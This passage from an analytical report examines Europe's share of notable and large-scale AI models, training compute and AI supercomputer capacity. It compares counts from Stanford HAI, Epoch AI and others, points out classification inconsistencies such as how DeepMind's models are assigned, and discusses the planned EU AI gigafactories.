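By 2024 there was almost no double counting, with 62 national credits for 61 models. Joint projects with universities had become rarer, and companies were releasing more models without a research paper, which leaves no author list to check. Stanford HAI may also have started using the developer's home country in practice, although its stated rule hadn't changed. Any of these changes would reduce Europe's credits even if European researchers did as much work as before.

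DeepMind is the most important case. The British count fell from eight in 2022 to four in 2023, the year DeepMind merged with Google Brain, and to none in 2024, as first published. Stanford HAI lists DeepMind's models under Google in its counts by organization. That shouldn't affect the country counts, because a model with an author in London should still count for the United Kingdom. Yet in 2025 Google had 14 notable models, several of them presumably with London authors, while the United Kingdom had one from any developer.

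Epoch AI also classifies DeepMind inconsistently. Its table of model scores lists Google DeepMind as American, including for Gemini 3 Pro, but another of its tables labels that model as British. If every Google model of 2025 were credited to Britain, Europe would have 16 notable models instead of two, or about 16% of the world total. That is an upper limit, since some of Google's models may have had no British authors. But no other factor that can be measured here affects the 2025 figure as much.

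Epoch's delay in finding lesser-known models seems to matter less. Between February and April 2026, the worldwide count for 2025 grew by seven, and Europe's didn't change. In the same ten weeks, the American count rose by nine, the Chinese by five and the South Korean by three. Those increases total 17, so some of the revision must have come from assigning countries to models already in the data. Ten weeks is a short test, though. Epoch added 37 models to its 2024 count over eleven months, and some of those may be European.

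### Europe's larger share of all recorded models

Europe does much better when the count includes every model in Epoch's database. In the policy chapter of the 2026 AI Index, Stanford HAI lists 666 models for Europe and Central Asia, counted cumulatively up to 2025, in a regional chart it uses to discuss countries' ability to build their own models.

| Region | All recorded models | Share |
|---|---|---|
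| United States | 1,618 | 44% |
| China | 849 | 23% |
| Europe and Central Asia | 666 | 18% |
| All other regions | 552 | 15% |

The United Kingdom accounts for 229 of the 666 models and France for 141. Since 2018, Epoch has recorded an average of 77 models a year from Europe and Central Asia, compared with two notable European models in 2025.

The wider count includes small and obscure models, so it is better evidence that Europeans are still building AI than that they are building important AI. It is also incomplete. Epoch AI added some of these models while researching subjects such as algorithmic progress and AI for biology, so a country strong in a field Epoch studied will have more entries.

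Even by this count, Europe has fallen further behind the United States. In 2018, Europe and Central Asia had 127 recorded models, 54% as many as the United States' 237. By 2025, they had 41% as many.

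## Europe's share of large-scale models, training compute and hardware

By September 2025, Epoch had recorded 453 large-scale models, meaning those trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Europe's share of them was about 12% or 19%, depending mainly on whether Google DeepMind's models count as European. Its share of the training compute was much smaller.

### Two conflicting counts of large-scale models

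Epoch AI publishes a short text and a data table with its chart of large-scale models by country, but the two do not match. According to the text, the EU has 45 models and the United Kingdom has 42. Over half of all large-scale models are American and a quarter are Chinese.

The table appears to give the United Kingdom 453 models, the United States 320 and China 169. But the chart stacks the countries on top of one another, and the table lists the height of each boundary. A country's own count is the gap between its boundary and the one below:

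United Kingdom: 453 − 444 = 9

United States: 320 − 169 = 151

The models' release dates support this reading. The boundary labelled "United Kingdom" rises at every new model, including American ones such as GPT-3, so it must be the running total for the whole world. Once the layers are separated, the British count rises at the release dates of four DeepMind models: AlphaStar, Gopher, AlphaCode and Chinchilla.

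| Date | UK | US | China | Multinational | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| End of 2021 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| End of 2022 | 5 | 12 | 4 | 15 | 8 | 44 |
| End of 2023 | 6 | 50 | 49 | 27 | 31 | 163 |
| End of 2024 | 9 | 109 | 107 | 52 | 52 | 329 |
| September 2025 | 9 | 151 | 169 | 63 | 61 | 453 |

The British counts from 2021 onward are probably one too high. Epoch smoothed the lines by averaging neighbouring points, which counted the first British model as 1.83 models. With or without the extra model, the British share fell from about a tenth at the end of 2022 to 2% in September 2025.

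The table also gives the United States a third of the models, fewer than China, while the text gives it "over half". Even with all 63 multinational models added, the American total would be 214 out of 453, or 47%. The text's claim was correct in April 2024, when Rahman and colleagues counted 43 American models and 19 Chinese ones out of 81. Epoch has since added so many older models that the table now has about 200 up to that date, including 64 American and 65 Chinese. Epoch seems to have updated the European numbers in the text but not the sentence about the United States and China.

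### Whether the DeepMind merger explains the gap

Epoch AI credited the United Kingdom with six large-scale models in October 2024 and 41 by September 2025. The table shows only two new British models in those eleven months, so nearly all of the increase must have come from a change in how Epoch assigned models or from older models added to the data.

Google DeepMind is the most likely reason the text gives Britain 42 models, 33 more than the table does. Under Rahman and colleagues' rule, nothing DeepMind has released since it merged with Google Brain in April 2023 counts as British, which helps to explain why the table's British count grew so slowly. In the text, Epoch may now credit Google DeepMind's models to Britain. About 46 of the table's multinational models came out after the merger, and these could include the extra 33.

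The merger can't explain everything, though. The EU's count in the text also rose, from 14 to 45, while the total number of models only about doubled. And the table lists Google's chatbot Meena as multinational, although it dates from January 2020, three years before the merger.

A difference in counting rules would explain all of this. If the figures in the text count a model under every country in its record, then Gemini counts as both British and American, and BLOOM adds to both the EU and American totals. The chart lists both models as "Multinational". This is an inference, as Epoch AI doesn't give a reason for the jump.

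Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025) uses Epoch's own file, so it can't settle whether the EU's 45 models include joint projects. It also keeps "Multinational" as a separate category, although Our World in Data states that one model can count for several countries. It lists the countries with at least one large-scale model, of which only Finland, France and Germany are in the EU. If all 45 EU models were in the table's "Other" column, eleven other countries, including South Korea, Japan and Israel, would have to share the remaining 16. That is possible but unlikely, so the EU's 45 probably includes some joint projects.

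Europe has 54 models, or 12%, if the table's nine British models are added to the text's 45 EU models. Using the text's figure of 42 British models instead raises the total to 87, or 19%. The higher total counts any models with both British and EU developers twice.

### Training compute by year

Model counts don't reflect differences in compute. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg instead adds up the compute of Epoch's notable models for each year and calculates each region's share of the total.

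Poleg splits a multinational model's compute equally among its countries. For example, Epoch estimates that Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 Ultra took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the United States and the United Kingdom would each get 2.5 × 10^25. This avoids counting the model twice, but it doesn't account for how much of the work each country did.

Poleg finds that the United States and China now account for nearly all training compute. But this count excludes models without a compute estimate, so a Gemini model with no estimate adds nothing to Britain's share.

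Poleg's chart combines Europe with the rest of the world, and there seems to be no published series for Europe alone. As a rough substitute, the figures below compare each year's largest European model with the largest anywhere. Compute is in units of 10^23 FLOP, and percentages give the European model's compute as a share of the largest model's.

| Year | Largest anywhere | Largest European, with DeepMind | Largest European, without DeepMind |
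|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | AlphaStar, over 1 | AlphaStar (100%) | None identified |
| 2020 | GPT-3, 3.14 | None identified | None identified |
| 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG, 8.6 | Gopher, 6.31 (73%) | None identified |
| 2022 | PaLM, about 25 | Chinchilla, 5.76 (23%) | Luminous-supreme, 3.55 (14%) |
| 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, about 500 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra (100%) | Mixtral 8x7B, 7.7 (1.5%) |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1-405B, about 380 | Mistral Large 2, 210 (55%) | Mistral Large 2, 210 (55%) |
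| 2025 | Grok 4, about 5,000 | Mistral Large 3, 49 to 74 (1% to 1.5%) | Mistral Large 3, 49 to 74 (1% to 1.5%) |

AlphaStar is counted here as a large-scale model because it is the only 2019 entry in Epoch's chart, which suggests that Epoch accepts the higher of the two possible compute estimates for it. Gemini 1.0 Ultra is in the 2023 row because the table dates it by its announcement. The figure for Llama 3.1-405B comes from applying the usual formula to its 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. The 2024 and 2025 rows omit Google's Gemini models because there is no reliable compute figure for them. Including them could make the figures in the "with DeepMind" column much higher.

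Without DeepMind, Europe's share falls from 14% to 1.5%, rises to 55%, then drops to about 1%. These swings come from single releases, mostly Mistral's, so they aren't good evidence of a trend. Including DeepMind makes the biggest difference in 2023, because even Britain's half of the compute for Gemini 1.0 Ultra would be 32 times the compute for Mixtral 8x7B.

Adding up the training compute of all the models from a year would make the comparison less dependent on one European release, but a few huge models would still dominate the total. Grok 4 used as much compute as 5,000 models at the large-scale threshold, which is eleven times the number of large-scale models Epoch had recorded. Another hundred European models at the threshold in 2025 would together have used only 2% as much compute as Grok 4.

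An error in the estimate for a single model can also change a region's share a lot. If Grok 4 and Mistral Large 3 were the only models of 2025, and Large 3 took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, Europe's share would be 1.2% using Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. If Grok 4 had used a tenth of that estimate, which is within the range for a "Speculative" label, Europe's share would be 11%.

The figures are slightly firmer for the very largest models. *Built for Purpose?* (Sieker, 2025), a policy brief for the think tank interface and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, counted 36 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by October 2025. Of these, 28 were American, six were Chinese and two were European, both from Mistral. Sieker evidently counted Google DeepMind's models as American.

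Two out of 36 is about 6%, but Mistral's share of the compute was smaller. By Epoch's estimates, Mistral Large and Large 2 took 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP between them. Assuming that Grok 4 is among the 36, and that each of the other 33 models took at least 10^25 FLOP, the total is:

3.2 × 10^25 + 50 × 10^25 + 33 × 10^25 = 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP

Mistral's share is therefore at most about 4%. The estimates for individual models are very uncertain, but this figure covers two and a half years of releases, so it depends less on any one year.

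### Where the AI chips are

Regions can also be compared by their hardware. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled a dataset of 501 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. They included only systems that had AI chips on a single campus and, when they began operating, at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system.

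The researchers ran automated web searches for terms such as "GPU cluster", both country by country and in 12-day windows across the period. They used GPT-4o to extract the names and chip counts of possible systems from the results, then checked each system by hand. They also used existing lists, including the Top500 ranking of supercomputers.

The shares below are from Epoch AI, from May 2025, and the capacities are from Pilz and colleagues, for March 2025. An H100-equivalent is the performance of one Nvidia H100 chip.

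| Region | Share of performance | Capacity (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 74.5% | 850,000 |
| China | 14.1% | 110,000 |
| EU | 4.8% | 50,000 |
| Norway | 1.8% | |
| Japan | 1.4% | |
| All others | 3.5% | |

The American total is 17 times the EU's. The EU and Norway together had 6.6%. The United Kingdom is counted under "all others", so its share was at most 1.4%. If every system under "all others" were European, Europe would have about 10%, so its share in the dataset is between 7% and 10%.

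These shares are uncertain because the dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity. Pilz and colleagues found about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. Epoch AI estimates that the dataset covers less than 4% of Google's own chips, and warns that a country's share could easily be off by five percentage points or more, an error as large as the EU's entire share.

The gaps in the dataset probably inflate Europe's share. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the dataset is likely to be more complete for public systems than for the huge private ones in the United States. The data are also getting old, since Epoch AI has deprecated the dataset and now directs users to another on the largest data centres.

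### From public supercomputers to private ones

Companies owned about 40% of the computing power in the dataset in 2019 and 80% in 2025. According to Epoch AI, private capacity grew 2.7-fold a year and public capacity 1.8-fold. Over six years, those rates compound to a 390-fold increase for companies and a 34-fold increase for governments and universities.

Public supercomputing grew very fast but lost most of its share. Governments usually build a few machines for scientific research, while big technology companies build dozens to train models and run them for millions of users. Pilz and colleagues put the cost of the most expensive government systems at about $600 million each. xAI's Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, cost about $7 billion.

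This put countries that relied on public supercomputers at a disadvantage. The United Kingdom, Germany and France all had strong public programmes, but American companies were buying most of the chips. Three of them, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, already had 68% of the cloud computing market in 2019. BigScience trained BLOOM on 384 chips of the French public supercomputer Jean Zay, while Colossus had 200,000 chips.

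Bruegel (2024), a think tank in Brussels, argued that the EU's public supercomputer network was not adapted to AI modelling, and that catching up with the big technology companies was already too expensive for EU budgets.

Europe did not lose a large share of the world's AI chips after 2019, because its share was already small. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the United States had about 70% of the capacity at the start of 2019 and China about 20%, which left about 10% for all other countries, the same as in 2025. European countries' earlier strength was in traditional supercomputing, which mostly didn't carry over to AI.

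### Who uses the chips

Chips can be in a different country from the company that owns them or the developer that trains models on them. If a company in Paris trains a model on chips rented in Texas, Europe's totals in these statistics include the model but not the hardware. An American company's data centre in Norway adds to Europe's hardware total, but possibly not to its model count.

Ownership is even more concentrated than location. Sieker cites research by Hawkins and colleagues, which found that American and Chinese companies operate 95% of commercially available AI computing. Some of the capacity in Europe must therefore belong to American companies, which decide how much of it to rent out.

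Companies also use many chips to run finished models for customers, and a data centre that does only this adds nothing to a region's training compute. Europe's share of the compute used to train the largest models can therefore be much smaller than its 7% to 10% share of recorded hardware.

### Estimates for 2026 and the planned gigafactories

More recently, the Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* and Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* both estimate Europe's share of AI computing at about 5%. The forecast, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, assumes a fall from the 6% to 7% that analysts reported for early 2025. That earlier range is close to Epoch's combined share for the EU and Norway.

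Europe 2031 measures capacity by the electrical power of AI data centres. It projects that Europe's share will rise to 8% in 2028, then fall to just over 5% in 2031. European capacity could grow tenfold in five years, from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 gigawatts by 2031, out of roughly 370 worldwide. Europe's share would be about the same in 2031 as in 2026.

The near-term numbers are not very consistent. In the forecast, the world starts 2026 with about 30 gigawatts and capacity grows 2.2-fold a year, which would mean 66 gigawatts by the end of the year. Europe's 2 gigawatts would then be only 3% of the total. The forecast for later years also assumes that developers will complete most of their announced data centres. Europe 2031 suggests that Europe could aim for a 15% share by 2031 with a much more ambitious policy.

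The EU's main response is to build more capacity. In April 2025, the European Commission proposed five "AI gigafactories" for training and running frontier models, each with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents. A €20 billion fund would pay for about a third of the capital costs. The Commission also plans 19 smaller "AI factories" of up to 25,000 H100-equivalents each, for researchers, start-ups and smaller companies.

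The five gigafactories would add at least 500,000 H100-equivalents. Pilz and colleagues' dataset includes 50,000 in the EU, but its coverage is low, and the real number in March 2025 was probably between 250,000 and 500,000. The gigafactories would therefore at least double the EU's March 2025 capacity.

The gigafactories would be small by the standards of the leading American sites. One gigafactory of the minimum size would have half the capacity that Colossus had in March 2025. In Epoch's data, xAI's planned Colossus 2 would have about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, nearly three times the combined minimum for all five gigafactories. Pilz and colleagues expect the leading system to reach 3 million by June 2028 if the largest systems keep growing at their recent rate.

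Sieker objects that Europe may not have enough customers. American developers build clusters of this size for a few laboratories with enormous computing needs, such as OpenAI and xAI, and Europe has only one leading laboratory, Mistral. Sieker therefore recommends designing the gigafactories to serve many smaller users with technical support as well as chips, and asking bidders to show how much computing their customers will need.

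Mistral's own training runs support this objection. Mistral trained Large 3 on 3,000 chips, about 3% of what a single gigafactory would have. It might well train larger models if it could get more chips, but it may not need the EU's. Epoch AI lists Mistral as the user of a one-gigawatt campus that the cloud company Fluidstack plans to build in France by 2028. Epoch estimates the campus's capacity at 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than twice the minimum for the five gigafactories combined.
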